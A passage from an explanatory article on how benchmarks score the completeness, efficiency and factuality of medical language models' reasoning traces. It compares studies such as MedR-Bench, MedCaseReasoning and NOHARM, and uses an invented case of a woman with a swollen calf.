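Part of the fall in completeness comes from how it is scored, because the reference steps can still depend on test results that the model never requested. In one case, a 21-year-old man had Traboulsi syndrome, a rare inherited disorder that affects the eyes and face. Two of the six reference steps depend on his genetic test. A model that never requested the test could have reasoned perfectly from what it had and still scored only 4 ÷ 6, or 0.67, for completeness. The same omission would also have lowered its recall.

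### Scores for treatment

The treatment scores below are again percentages.

| Model | Accuracy | Efficiency | Factuality | Completeness |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| o3-mini | 27.0 | 94.7 | 96.8 | 70.6 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking | 25.7 | 93.7 | 97.0 | 75.9 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 30.5 | 95.3 | 94.6 | 68.1 |
| Qwen-QwQ | 20.9 | 84.8 | 94.4 | 77.7 |
| Baichuan-M1 | 30.7 | 88.5 | 96.6 | 70.2 |

Factuality was above 95% for three models and just below that for the other two, but even the best model had only about 30% of its plans marked correct. A plan can be based on true statements and still differ from the one the patient's doctors chose.

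The order of the models on completeness is almost the reverse of their order on accuracy. Qwen-QwQ covered the most reference steps but had the fewest correct treatment plans, so a hospital choosing among these models by completeness would have picked the one with the lowest treatment accuracy. DeepSeek-R1 covered the fewest steps and came within a fraction of a point of the highest accuracy. With only five models, and small differences between most of them, this isn't good evidence that thorough reasoning leads to worse plans.

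A doctor also can't tell from these averages whether the correct plans came with better traces than the incorrect ones. That would require a case-by-case comparison, which other researchers could make using the cases, model responses and code that Qiu and colleagues released.

The scores for rare diseases were close to those for all diseases. Treatment accuracy was 23% for rare diseases and 27% for all diseases with o3-mini, and 27% and 31% with DeepSeek-R1. Qiu and colleagues interpret these differences as a gap in the models' knowledge of rare conditions, but the margins of error are wide enough that the differences could be due to chance.

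### The same model with two different traces

DeepSeek-R1 was the only model for which Qiu and colleagues scored both the thinking text and the justification in the answer. For diagnosis with the full record, the thinking text scored higher than the justification on completeness (91% against 78%) but lower on efficiency (90% against 97%). Factuality differed by about one point. Treatment showed the same pattern, with completeness of 80% against 68% and efficiency of 89% against 95%.

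In the diagnostic task, DeepSeek-R1's thinking text scored 13 points higher on completeness than its justification, a difference larger than the eight-point gap between the best and worst of the five models. Scoring the thinking text for DeepSeek-R1 and the justification for the others would have moved it from third place to first. Both texts came with the same diagnosis, so none of the difference reflects a better diagnosis.

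### Newer models

Few researchers have published all three scores for the models that have replaced these five. *Medmarks* (Warner, Grandhi and colleagues, 2026) includes MedR-Bench in a suite of 30 medical benchmarks run on models up to GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Pro. It ranks the models by their overall win rate across benchmarks, which doesn't separate the quality of a trace from the quality of an answer.

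In the closest follow-up, *GSEM*, Han, Fan and colleagues (2026) tested two newer models on 329 of the diagnosis cases and 148 of the treatment cases. DeepSeek-V3.2 got 88% of diagnoses and 57% of treatment plans right, and Qwen3.5-35B got 90% and 60%. Diagnostic accuracy had hardly changed since the original study, while treatment accuracy was nearly double the earlier best.

Some of that gain may not be real. Han and colleagues used a different judge and only part of the benchmark. Both models are also newer than the case reports, so they may have seen the reports in training. Qiu and colleagues had tried to rule this out for the original five models.

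Han and colleagues reported efficiency, factuality and completeness only for four systems that give a model notes from earlier cases before it answers. Efficiency was between 98% and 99% for all four on both tasks, so it no longer distinguished them. Factuality on diagnosis ranged from 59% to 85%, well below the 94% to 98% that most of the 2025 models had scored with the full record. Systems built on newer models are unlikely to have made so many more false statements. The new judge, DeepSeek-V3.2, may have been stricter than GPT-4o, although irrelevant notes could also have misled the models.

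On treatment, GraphRAG had the best factuality and completeness of the four systems, at 92% and 76%. GSEM, the researchers' own system, scored 84% and 70%. But GSEM's plans were right more often than GraphRAG's, at 95% versus 87% with DeepSeek-V3.2 and 67% versus 47% with Qwen3.5-35B. With only 148 cases, the reasoning scores have wide margins of error, so GraphRAG's lead on them is uncertain. Even so, Han and colleagues reasonably conclude that a higher reasoning score need not mean a more reliable decision.

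The nearest evidence on models that hospitals could use today comes from a benchmark that scores actions instead of traces. *KlinikeBench* (2026) measures whether a model reaches the diagnosis, asks the required questions, and completes the required clinical actions. Claude Opus 5 diagnosed 91% of cases correctly and covered 90% of the required questions, but it met every criterion in only 29% of cases. Its main shortfall was in required actions, where it scored 44%. The 31 models averaged 74% diagnostic accuracy and met every criterion in an average of 13% of cases.

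## Scoring completeness

To score completeness, an evaluator first has to decide what a good trace for the case should cover. These reference steps usually come from the discussion section of a published case report, from experts who write them, or from criteria that physicians set for each stage of a decision.

Doctors' reasons are easiest to collect from case reports, because a language model can extract them from thousands of discussion sections, as GPT-4o did for Qiu and colleagues. But the doctors were writing for a journal, so they concentrated on what was unusual about the patient.

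Experts can cover the ordinary steps too, as they did for the benchmark MedThink-Bench. In *Prompting language influences diagnostic reasoning and accuracy of large language models* (2026), physicians wrote out their own reasoning for each case. If they mentioned alternative diagnoses and the model did not, the model scored zero for that part. But one expert's list reflects that expert's habits. Doctors who write marking checklists often disagree about what to include, according to *Evidence based checklists for objective structured clinical examinations*. *MedAgent-R1* (2026) deals with this by having three annotators write lists independently and keeping the claims that at least two endorse.

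Physicians can divide a decision into stages, such as reading the results and recommending the next step, and write separate criteria for each. This approach takes the most work, but it lets an evaluator see where a model loses marks as well as how many it loses.

### Reasons extracted from case reports

In *MedCaseReasoning*, Wu, Wu and colleagues (2025) started with 98,994 open-access case reports and kept the 28,313 that contained the word "differential". OpenAI's o4-mini turned each report into a description of the patient that stops before the diagnosis, a numbered list of reasons, and the final diagnosis. It was instructed to include every alternative diagnosis in the report and to support each reason with a quotation. Two language models then filtered out poor cases, leaving 14,489, of which 897 formed the test set. Four physicians reviewed 100 cases and found the reasons faithful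 to the report and clinically relevant in 93% of them.

In one case, a patient developed psychosis after a liver transplant for Wilson disease, which makes copper build up in the body. The doctors diagnosed schizophrenia for three reasons. They found no sign that the Wilson disease had returned, the psychosis didn't follow the level of the anti-rejection drug tacrolimus, and no other illness or drug use explained the psychosis. A small model, Llama-3.1-8B, attributed the psychosis to the transplant and gave only the first of the three reasons, so it scored one out of three.

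Wu and colleagues call the average of these fractions "reasoning recall", which is the same measure as completeness. They used o4-mini to classify whether each trace contained each reason. A physician checked 89 of these classifications, from 33 cases, and agreed with 84 (94%). The five errors came from only two cases.

| Model | Reasoning recall | Correct at least once in ten attempts |
| --- | --- | --- |
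| DeepSeek-R1 | 64.2% | 48.0% |
| QwQ-32B | 59.0% | 39.8% |
| m1-7b-23k | 49.5% | 29.1% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 45.1% | 33.2% |
| MedReason-8B | 40.7% | 38.2% |
| Qwen-2.5-7B | 32.4% | 28.7% |

OpenAI's o3 was more accurate than any of these, at 64.5%, but has no recall score because OpenAI doesn't release its full traces. Most of the reasons missing from the other models' traces were alternative diagnoses or findings that ruled out common diagnoses.

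DeepSeek-R1's 64.2% may overstate how complete its traces are in ordinary use. Each model attempted every case ten times, and Wu and colleagues scored a trace that led to a correct answer whenever there was one. A doctor who asks once gets whichever trace the model produces, and DeepSeek-R1 was right on only 32% of single attempts.

Across models, recall correlated with accuracy (r = 0.71) and slightly more strongly with trace length (r = 0.79). Wu and colleagues take the first correlation as a sign that recall can stand in for a model's performance. But the p-values they report, 0.049 and 0.020, correspond to only eight models. With so few, the 95% confidence interval for the correlation with accuracy runs from about 0.01 to 0.94, so the true relationship could be very strong or almost absent. Their choice of traces may also have created part of this correlation, since more accurate models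 had more of their recall scored on correct answers.

Training models on the extracted reasons raised both recall and accuracy. MedReason-8B's recall rose from 41% to 52% and its accuracy from 38% to 50%. It was then slightly more accurate than DeepSeek-R1, but its recall was still 12 points lower.

### Criteria for each stage

*An evidence-traceable benchmark of clinical reasoning in large language models* (Zhao, Yang and colleagues, 2026) presents Med Evidence Bench, in which each criterion that makes a medical claim links to a supporting passage in a guideline or textbook. Fourteen clinicians worked on its 1,536 items. Some are multiple-choice questions about guidelines, some are short scenarios with a stated question, and 365 are real patients' complete laboratory reports, with no stated question. The physicians divided the criteria for the laboratory reports into six stages.

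| Stage | What the response has to do | Mean score of ten models |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Clinical information | Identify the relevant findings and abnormal results | 77.0% |
| Calculation | Work out and interpret any score or corrected value the case calls for | 39.2% |
| Evidence matching | State the rule that applies and name a source for it | 16.5% |
| Evidence application | Apply the rule to this patient | 36.6% |
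| Recommendation | Propose suitable next steps | 16.0% |
| Critical errors | Avoid listed errors, such as altering a result or misusing a threshold | 95.5% |

One item concerns the risk of liver scarring in a patient with fatty liver disease. A model must identify the abnormal liver results, calculate a fibrosis score from them, find the guideline's threshold for that score, determine whether the patient is above or below it, and suggest what to do next. The physicians weighted each criterion by its clinical importance and the harm an error could cause. The overall score is the share of available points that a model earns, but a response with any of the listed critical errors earns no points for the item.

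All ten models answered at least 97% of the guideline questions correctly. They earned 29% to 66% of the points on the short scenarios and 18% to 45% on the laboratory reports. The automated grader that did the marking agreed with the majority of three physicians on 94.5% of the 1,296 judgements they checked.

The low score for evidence matching is partly due to the prompts, which asked only for an interpretation of the case, while the criteria required a named source, usually a Chinese guideline. A response could reach the right conclusion and still lose those marks. The low score for recommendations is more worrying, but no physicians took the test, so it isn't clear how many of the expected recommendations a good doctor would have made. The models included GPT-5.6 Sol, which is older than OpenAI's current GPT-6.2 Astra.

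Zhao and colleagues scored the models' responses, not their thinking text. A model would have lost the mark if a repeat test appeared in its thinking text but not in its response.

### Reasons that nobody had at the time

Doctors write case reports after they know the diagnosis, so some reference steps may depend on results that the model never saw, as in the Traboulsi case. MedCaseReasoning includes a 47-year-old woman with a rare breast cancer called sebaceous carcinoma. The description given to the model ends with her decision to have the breast removed. Both reference reasons depend on features of the tumour cells that the description doesn't mention, so even a sound trace could score zero. Wu and colleagues used a separate filtering step in which a model was told to flag reasons based on withheld results, but this case stayed in the dataset.

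The simplest remedy is to remove such steps from the reference, or to score them only after the model has received the result. Chen, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Right Diagnosis, Unsafe Route*, wrote four rules for a judge that knows the final diagnosis and has to mark the decisions that came before it:

- Judge each decision on the evidence available at the time.
- Accept clinically defensible alternatives.
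- Don't penalise a missed diagnosis before the evidence supports it.
- Record moderate or severe potential harm only if there is a credible consequence for this patient.

They use these rules to mark decisions, but the first three would suit reference steps equally well.

Another option is to use reasoning a doctor produced before learning the answer. At the clinicopathological conferences of Massachusetts General Hospital, an expert works through a case using only the history and early test results, as *Towards Accurate Differential Diagnosis with Large Language Models* (2023) describes. *The New England Journal of Medicine* publishes the transcripts. These cases exist for teaching, though, and *Teaching large language models to reason like expert diagnosticians* (2025) warns that they are highly curated and show an idealised version of expert reasoning.

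Hindsight can also affect the description the model reads. Zhu, Li and Mao (2026), in *Where Does Hindsight Enter Clinical Agent Benchmarks?*, gave four language models different descriptions of the same 1,053 hospital admissions. The models diagnosed 25.4% correctly from a reconstruction of what the hospital knew when each patient arrived, and 39.7% from the kind of summary that benchmarks use, which a language model writes from notes made after the diagnosis. Removing the names of diagnoses from the text didn't narrow the gap.

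Hindsight may explain only part of the difference of about 14 points, because the arrival records also lack the history a doctor would have taken at the bedside. Zhu and colleagues measured accuracy, but a summary that already picks out the important findings probably also makes it easier for a model to mention them. They recommend building cases from information recorded when the patient arrived, or at least reporting a score on such cases alongside the usual one.

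### Routine steps that reports leave out

If the woman with the swollen calf had normal kidneys, a report on her case might never mention them. A trace that ignored her kidneys could then score 100% for completeness, even though checking them before a scan with contrast dye is good practice. Because case reports may not list every step, Wu and colleagues didn't penalise models for adding steps that the report lacks. But a model also loses no points for skipping a sensible check that the report leaves out.

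Experts can add routine steps to the list. *ClinDEF* (2025), for example, awards two points for each part of the medical history, such as medicines, allergies and family history, up to ten points.

Longer lists aren't necessarily better. In medical schools' practical exams, known as OSCEs, examiners use checklists to record what students do. Yudkowsky, Park and colleagues (2014), in *Clinically Discriminating Checklists Versus Thoroughness Checklists*, cite earlier research on physical examinations in which checklists limited to items that help distinguish between competing diagnoses gave more generalisable scores than checklists that covered everything. For the woman with the swollen calf, such a list would include the calf and the absence of fever but not her family history of diabetes. An evaluator could use a short list like this for the diagnosis and add the safety checks separately.

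### Valid alternatives that lose marks

A doctor might reasonably start with an ultrasound of the woman's calf. If it shows a clot in one of the large leg veins, she needs a blood thinner anyway, and she may not need a lung scan with contrast dye. A trace that argues for starting with the ultrasound would miss any reference step about the lung scan.

In *A Living Benchmark for Information Retrieval from Electronic Health Records* (2026), 87 of 100 sampled questions about patient records had more than one valid interpretation. Scoring against a single reference answer substantially understated the models' performance. The questions were about finding information, not choosing a treatment.

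One remedy is to write several complete references and score the trace against the closest one. *Unveiling Fine-Grained Visual Traces* (2026) does this for science and mathematics problems. The method would work for the woman with the swollen calf, with one reference for the scan and another for the ultrasound. However, the number of references grows quickly when several steps each have alternatives.

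Marking individual steps as interchangeable takes less work. In *First, do NOHARM*, Wu, Nateghi Haredasht and colleagues (2025) asked physicians to rate 4,249 possible actions across 100 consultation cases and let them link equivalent options, such as two suitable antibiotics. Under the rubric that Jiang and colleagues propose, a trace can earn full marks for completeness if it covers the required steps "or clinically defensible equivalents", which the rater must judge. This allows for alternatives that nobody predicted, but raters may disagree about what is defensible.

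*MedAgent-R1* requires at least two of three annotators to endorse a claim, which doesn't solve this problem and may make it worse. If two annotators prefer the scan and one prefers the ultrasound, the ultrasound enters the reference only if at least one of the others accepts it on review.

### Long traces that mention everything

A model can raise its completeness score by writing a longer trace that lists every diagnosis it can think of. MedCaseReasoning reports a correlation of 0.79 between trace length and recall, which is consistent with this, but the same correlation would also appear if better models simply wrote more.

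Zhao and colleagues tested the effect of length more directly by asking DeepSeek-V4-Pro and Qwen3.8-Max to interpret the same cases concisely, normally or in detail. Scores rose by about 5.8 percentage points for every extra 1,000 characters. Some of the extra text was probably useful, so padding explains only part of the rise. When they adjusted all ten models' scores for length, the ranking on the laboratory reports stayed the same, but Kimi-K3 replaced Doubao-Seed-2.1-Pro in second place on the short scenarios.

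Length is a particularly poor thing to reward in a trace. Ferdinan and colleagues cite a study of DeepSeek-R1 in which traces for wrong answers averaged more than twice the length of those for right answers. Harder cases probably account for some of the difference, but a score that favours long traces could still favour those most likely to end in a wrong answer.

*CLExEval* (2026) uses a single score that rewards coverage of the key findings and penalises irrelevant information. The drawback is that a low score could mean either that the trace missed something or that it included too much. NOHARM instead reports recall and precision separately, so a model that recommends everything gets high recall but low precision. In NOHARM, reducing recall for responses longer than the longest expert reference barely changed the ranking of the models.

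### Omissions that matter more than others

If every item on a completeness checklist has equal weight, a trace that recommends a blood thinner and overlooks a recent brain haemorrhage loses no more marks than one that doesn't mention the absence of a cough. *Patient-specific rubric-based evaluation of large language models across longitudinal cancer care* (2026) still uses equal weights, and scores every omission zero on its criterion, whatever its consequences. Checklists used to examine medical students have the same problem. *Development of a dynamic clinical assessment for finals* points out that a student can collect many marks, miss something essential and still pass.

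NOHARM weights errors by the harm they could cause, with 1 for mild, 8 for moderate and 24 for severe. The table below applies those weights to the five reference steps for the woman with the swollen calf, using invented harm ratings. The first trace is the ten-step trace from the worked example, and the second covers different steps.

| Reference step | Harm if missed | Weight | First trace | Second trace |
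| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| The surgery, calf and heart rate point to a clot | Severe | 24 | Covered | Covered |
| Pneumonia is less likely without fever or cough | Mild | 1 | Covered | Missed |
| A D-dimer test can't rule out a clot | Mild | 1 | Covered | Missed |
| A heart attack is possible and calls for an electrocardiogram | Severe | 24 | Missed | Covered |
| Consider a blood thinner before the scan result arrives | Moderate | 8 | Missed | Covered |
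| **Completeness with equal weights** | | | 0.60 | 0.60 |
| **Completeness with harm weights** | | | 0.45 | 0.97 |

Omissions are worth scoring because they made up more than 80% of the potentially severe errors that AI systems made on the NOHARM benchmark. Depending on the system, up to 24.6% of cases contained such an error. NOHARM scores recommendations rather than traces, though, and its automated grader often counted an action as missing when the response implied it without stating it.

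The weights are partly arbitrary. The NOHARM researchers chose 1, 8 and 24 because similar weights produced nearly the same ranking of models, not because physicians had judged a severe error to be 24 times as bad as a mild one. Severity ratings also depend on the rater. In *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence* (2026), a study of AI-written clinical notes, leading models rated the severity of omissions differently until they were given a written rubric.

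An evaluator can avoid choosing exact weights by treating some steps as required. In *BrainTRACE* (2026), which tests reasoning about brain scans in six steps, an answer fails if it leaves out a required fact, and a case succeeds only if all six steps pass. Jiang and colleagues use a less strict five-point scale, on which a trace that omits several critical steps gets 1 and one that covers every critical step but misses some supporting ones gets 3. With either approach, physicians must still agree on which steps are critical, but that is easier than agreeing on a weight for each.

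Weighting may make little difference to comparisons between models. In *A Multi-Agent LLM Framework for Personalized Health Checkup Interpretation and Guidance* (2026), the gap between two systems in the main judge's scores was 0.103 points with weights and 0.109 without. This was a mild test because the heaviest items counted only 1.25 times as much as the others. *IatroBench* (2026) counted omissions in the most urgent emergencies four times as much as those in its control cases, and three of its hypotheses held with or without the weights. A hospital choosing between two models might therefore make the same decision either way, but a doctor reading one trace needs to know whether the missing step was important, such as the electrocardiogram, or minor, such as the cough.

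## Scoring efficiency and fragmentation

Completeness tends to reward long traces, so evaluators need another score that catches padding. Efficiency serves that purpose, but a rater who calls a trace inefficient may be thinking of any of four faults:

- Length: the trace contains a lot of text.
- Repetition: the same point appears more than once.
- Irrelevance: some of the text has no bearing on the decision.
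- Fragmentation: the steps don't connect, so a reader can't follow how the evidence leads to the conclusion.

These faults often occur together but can occur separately. The two invented traces below, for the woman with the swollen calf, both end with the correct recommendation. The brackets show how MedR-Bench would probably label the steps of the long trace.

| Step | Short trace | Long trace |
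| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | Her swollen calf suggests a clot in the leg. | She is 54 and has been breathless for two days, with pain when she breathes in. (Citation) |
| 2 | Pneumonia can cause pain on breathing in. | She had knee surgery three weeks ago, and her left calf is swollen. (Citation) |
| 3 | A D-dimer test is unhelpful so soon after surgery. | Surgery and a swollen calf suggest a clot in the leg, and part of it could have travelled to her lungs. (Reasoning) |
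| 4 | Her kidney function matters. | That would explain both the breathlessness and her fast heart rate. (Reasoning) |
| 5 | She needs a CT scan of the lung arteries. | Pneumonia could also explain the pain, but it is less likely without a fever or cough. (Reasoning) |
| 6 | | So a clot in the lungs is still the best explanation. (Repetition) |
| 7 | | Her risk is high, so a normal D-dimer result would not rule out a clot. (Reasoning) |
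| 8 | | A D-dimer test would therefore not settle the question. (Repetition) |
| 9 | | A CT scan of the lung arteries would settle it, so she should have one. (Reasoning) |
| 10 | | The scan uses contrast dye, which can harm weak kidneys, so someone should check her kidney function first. (Reasoning) |

All five steps of the short trace would probably count as reasoning, which would give it an efficiency of 5 ÷ 5, or 1.00. The long trace scores 6 ÷ 10, or 0.60, yet it is much easier to follow. The short trace doesn't explain what a clot in the leg has to do with the lungs. It also brings up pneumonia but leaves open whether the patient has it, and it mentions her kidneys but not the dye.

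Repetition in the long trace therefore lowers a step-counting score, but fragmentation in the short one doesn't. Fragmentation doesn't lower completeness or factuality either. Shuffling the ten steps of the long trace would make the argument hard to follow, but it shouldn't change any of the three scores much, because the same reference steps would still be present and the same statements would still be true. Length alone doesn't lower efficiency, since a trace with 40 useful steps still scores 1.00.

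### Restating the patient's findings

The long trace loses marks for its first two steps because they only restate the record. Similar sentences can earn marks under R-IDEA, the rubric for doctors' notes. One of the rubric's four parts is an interpretive summary of the patient, according to *Conditional Perplexity Scoring for Large Language Model−Generated Differential Diagnoses in Case Reports*.

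The two instruments suit different readers. Clinicians use R-IDEA to score texts such as the trainees' hospital admission notes in *Large Language Model–Based Assessment of Clinical Reasoning Documentation*. The next doctor to read such a note may never have met the patient, so restating the patient's details can help. When GPT-4o labels a reasoning step for Qiu and colleagues, it already has the patient's record, so repeating those details adds no information.

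The conflict mostly disappears when a summary also interprets. "Recent surgery, a swollen calf and a fast heart rate all point to a clot" draws a conclusion, so it should count as reasoning under one scheme and as part of a good summary under the other. A summary that selects findings without drawing a conclusion is a harder case. If the woman's record ran to four pages, picking out her surgery, calf and heart rate would take judgement, but the resulting sentence would only restate the record.

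An evaluator could exclude one opening summary from the efficiency count and grade it separately for accuracy and choice of findings. For the long trace, this would raise efficiency from 0.60 to 6 ÷ 8, or 0.75. Any later restatement would still lower the score.

### Separate scores for redundancy and coherence

To detect fragmentation, an evaluator has to score the connections between steps. *A Proposed Rubric for Evaluating Expressed Clinical Reasoning* does this by scoring coherence and efficiency on separate five-point scales. A trace gets 2 for coherence if the reader can't reliably reconstruct how the model got from the evidence to its conclusions. The short trace fits that description, but it could still get 4 or 5 for efficiency. Nobody has yet tested how well raters agree when using these scales.

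Xiao, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *MIRAMIND*, did test theirs. Their benchmark covers mental-health tasks, from exam questions in psychiatry to social media posts that may suggest depression. A language model, GPT-5 mini, scores each trace from 0 to 2 on several scales, including:

- Step adequacy: whether the trace is brief but sufficiently complete.
- Logical coherence: whether the patient's information or earlier steps support each step.
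- Informativeness: whether the steps add something that helps to reach the answer.

It also labels irrelevant and contradictory steps, which gives a separate rate for each.

Step adequacy is meant to penalise both missing and redundant steps, but the scoring instructions cover only redundant ones. A trace gets 2 if every part is essential, 1 if some of it could be shortened, and 0 if a reader could delete much of it without weakening the case for the decision. The short trace about the swollen calf could therefore get full marks despite its missing steps.

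Step adequacy was also the scale on which two human raters agreed least, although they gave the same score to 83% of 100 traces. They disagreed about whether a step was necessary or could just be shorter. The automated judge matched the human consensus on 69% of 70 traces (kappa 0.48).

Results from Xiao and colleagues show how much redundancy and coherence can diverge. They trained a small model, Mindora, on traces they had rewritten to remove self-corrections and abandoned ideas, and trained another version without the rewriting.

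| Model | Average steps | Step adequacy | Logical coherence | Informativeness |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Mindora | 5.0 | 0.86 | 1.06 | 0.99 |
| Mindora without rewriting | 10.0 | 0.19 | 0.99 | 1.00 |
| LLaMA-4 | 5.1 | 0.93 | 0.93 | 0.79 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 7.7 | 0.68 | 1.05 | 1.00 |
| Qwen-plus | 9.2 | 0.45 | 0.87 | 0.90 |

Without rewriting, the traces were twice as long and step adequacy fell by more than three-quarters, but coherence and informativeness hardly changed. LLaMA-4 had the highest step adequacy in the table and the lowest informativeness.

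These averages include a zero for every trace with a wrong answer, and the models got only about half the answers right, so an average near 1 is close to the maximum. The scores also can't be used to test whether efficient traces lead to better answers, because a wrong answer lowers the efficiency score by definition. Xiao and colleagues found the same pattern between the versions of Mindora when they scored only the traces with correct answers.

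### Longer traces and wrong answers

Moëll, Sand Aronsson and Akbar (2025), in *Medical reasoning in LLMs*, gave DeepSeek-R1 100 randomly chosen questions from MedQA, a multiple-choice set in the style of the US medical licensing exam. They told the model to answer with a single letter, so all its reasoning was in the trace. It got 93 right. Its traces averaged 3,648 characters for the right answers and 8,118 for the seven wrong ones (p = 0.032).

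One of the researchers, a practising clinician, reviewed the reasoning behind the errors.

| Question | Correct answer | Model's answer | Type of error |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Three-week-old vomiting bile | Pancreas formed abnormally | Blocked duodenum | Fixing on an early diagnosis |
| Respiratory failure after surgery | Blood clots | Pulmonary hypertension | Mistaking an effect for the cause |
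| Leg with no blood supply | Heparin first | Surgery | Misapplying a protocol |
| Porphyria, a blistering skin disease | Removing blood | Hydroxychloroquine | Reading too much into a lab value |
| Properties of an enzyme | Low maximum rate | High maximum rate | Confusing two similar enzymes |
| Heart murmur in a five-week-old | Indomethacin | Surgery | Misapplying a protocol |
| Flushing caused by niacin | Ibuprofen | Replacing niacin | Pursuing unlikely causes |

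The researchers noted repetition in two of the seven traces and overthinking in three, so the extra length was not always repetition. In the vomiting baby case, the trace reached the correct option, but the model then gave a different letter. That error is listed as fixing on an early diagnosis, but at least part of it was a slip in stating the answer.

With only seven wrong answers, the size of the difference is very uncertain. The reported averages and spreads give it a 95% confidence interval from about 500 to 8,400 characters. Moëll and colleagues suggest that doctors could treat a trace of under 5,000 characters as a sign of a reliable answer, and that software could rerun cases with longer traces. They chose this threshold after seeing the results. Judging by the reported spread, about 20 of the 93 right answers also had traces over 5,000 characters, so most of the flagged answers would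 have been right.

In Medmarks, Warner and colleagues also found that reasoning models of different sizes and from different developers typically wrote more on the questions they got wrong. But *MedReflect* (2025), which trained a model to correct its own answers, found almost no difference in length between right and wrong answers on MedQA. On a set of hard genetics questions, the model's right answers were longer, at 905 tokens compared with 762 for its wrong ones.

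Question difficulty seems to explain only part of the link between long traces and errors. *Why Chain of Thought Fails in Clinical Text Understanding* (2025) tested four older models on the same items with and without written reasoning. The models did worse on the items with long traces even when they answered directly, so those items were probably harder. But the longer the trace, the further the scores with written reasoning fell below the scores without it.

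Comparing traces for the same question controls for difficulty more directly. *What Characterizes Effective Reasoning?* (2025) made this comparison for ten models on maths and science problems and found that shorter traces were more often right. The share of steps in failed lines of reasoning predicted errors better than length did. If the same holds for clinical cases, an evaluator would learn more from that share than from the length of the trace.

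A fixed limit on length is harder to justify. *Constructing and Evaluating Clinical Reasoning Trajectories for Medical Agent* (2026) recommends at most four steps. The answer score rose slightly over the first four steps, from 0.859 to 0.872, and dropped to 0.656 beyond the sixth, while the measure of hallucination rose from 0.113 at step four to 0.392. But the cases that ran past six steps were probably harder, so cutting them off at four might not have helped. The limit would also exclude the long but sound trace about the swollen calf.

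### Repetition in unfinished traces

Some traces are long because the model keeps going after it has chosen a diagnosis. In the MamaReason study of mothers and children, 75 of the 94 unfinished traces already named a diagnosis, and the model usually kept it when the researchers made it finish. An earlier version of the model, which Adewuyi and colleagues had not yet trained with rewards, named a diagnosis in 75 of its 93 unfinished traces and kept it in 58 of those.

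In one trace, the model compared omphalocele and gastroschisis, two birth defects in which a baby's bowel lies outside the body. A sac covers the bowel in omphalocele but not in gastroschisis. The model weighed the evidence and chose gastroschisis, then repeated that conclusion many times, each time after a brief check for other conditions that added no new finding. Adewuyi and colleagues call this rehearsal and distinguish it from deliberation that uses the details of the case to compare alternatives.

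Repetition was measured as the share of four-word sequences that duplicated an earlier one. The median was about 50% in unfinished traces and 5% in finished ones, though some of this gap comes from length, because longer texts repeat more phrases. Unfinished traces led to a correct diagnosis 57% of the time once the model had finished, compared with 84% for the others. Heavy repetition was a sign that the model was stuck, but within each group, traces that led to right and wrong diagnoses had almost the same amount of repetition.

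An automated check for rehearsal should look for repeated statements that select a diagnosis, such as "let's go with gastroschisis", rather than repeated mentions of the diagnosis. In the last 500 tokens of thinking, the chosen diagnosis appeared at least twice in 71 of the 75 unfinished traces that named one, but also in 338 of 340 finished traces. Statements selecting the diagnosis recurred in 35 of the 75 unfinished traces and only 15 of the 340 finished ones.

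Clinicians found redundancy hard to judge even with a definition. Two of them reviewed 35 selected cases for overthinking, defined as at least three redundant passes through the possible diagnoses without new information. They agreed on 22 of the 35 (kappa 0.22). At least one reported overthinking in 20 cases, but both did in only seven.

### What makes a long trace hard to follow

Chen, Sritharan and colleagues (2026), in the non-clinical study *When the Chain Breaks*, asked nine experienced users of reasoning models what goes wrong when they read traces. The participants read a trace that contained errors, then tried to understand it, find the errors and explain their causes.

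Several users complained that the trace was too long or had no summary. Four couldn't connect premises to conclusions when the trace branched or went back to make a correction, and one of them also noticed abrupt jumps between statements. But one reader looked for errors in the places where the model kept repeating itself, and a summary without the repetition would have removed that clue.

Another 16 people used a tool that draws a trace as a diagram and marks possible errors. They worked through a maths problem and a question about baseball statistics. One participant found two faults in the baseball trace that an efficiency score could easily miss:

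- The model gathered facts about a player who might have been the answer, then dropped him without making the comparison.
- It introduced a statistic with "I'm not sure" and later treated the same statistic as established, with no new evidence.

In a clinical trace, the second fault might begin with "she may have had a clot before" and end with "given her previous clot". A step-counting score would count the later statement as a harmless repetition at worst, even though the trace now presents a guess as part of the patient's medical history.

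Efficiency scores can also penalise text that helps readers follow a trace. Chen and colleagues divided 13 traces into 2,030 sentences and found that 42% contained no checkable claim. Some of these sentences only introduced what came next. A sentence such as "Now consider pneumonia" adds no evidence and would probably count as redundant, but it helps a doctor see where one line of thought ends and another begins.

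Doctors may fill some gaps more easily than these participants did, because they know the medicine. They may also have less time to read.

### When extra text is useful

*A Proposed Rubric for Evaluating Expressed Clinical Reasoning* advises raters not to penalise extra explanation that clarifies uncertainty, safety, the evidence separating one diagnosis from another, or the link between findings and decisions. Suppose the long trace about the swollen calf ended with two more steps:

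- If the scan shows no clot, doctors should reconsider pneumonia and examine her heart.
- If her blood pressure drops before the scan, she needs emergency treatment.

Neither step helps the model choose the scan, so a judge following the MedR-Bench labels might call both redundant. Efficiency would then fall from 0.60 to 0.50 (6 ÷ 12), even though her doctor would want to read both steps. An evaluator could prevent this by telling the judge to count a step as effective if it could change what a doctor does next.

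Signs of hesitation can be worth keeping for the same reason. Xiao and colleagues removed self-corrections from Mindora's training traces partly because they think self-correction and excessive hedging make a judgement less clear. The rewritten style is easier to read, but a doctor who sees only one confident line of argument can't tell whether the model nearly chose something else.

Later text sometimes improves the diagnosis too. Adewuyi and colleagues tested taking the diagnosis as soon as the model had selected it twice in a trace, instead of reading to the end. This would have cut 24% of the text, but it would also have reduced the number of correctly diagnosed pairs from 129 to 122 out of 217. In one case, the model had settled on juvenile arthritis in an unfinished trace. It gave the correct diagnosis, a bone cancer called osteosarcoma, only when the researchers made it finish.

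## Scoring factuality

A trace can cover every reference step without repetition and still be unsound. The table lists three ways this could happen in a trace about the woman with the swollen calf.

| Kind of unsound step | Example | Does a factuality score catch it? |
| --- | --- | --- |
| False medical claim | "A normal D-dimer result rules out a clot in every patient." | Yes, if the checker knows or finds the correct fact |
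| Unsupported claim about the patient | "She has had a clot before." | Only if the checker compares the step with her record |
| Invalid inference | "Pneumonia can cause pain on breathing in, and she has that pain, so she has pneumonia." | Often not, because both premises are true |

In MedR-Bench, GPT-4o could catch the invented clot because it has the patient's record. But it checks only effective steps, so if a trace misquoted her heart rate as 92 and GPT-4o labelled that step a citation, the error would not lower the factuality score.

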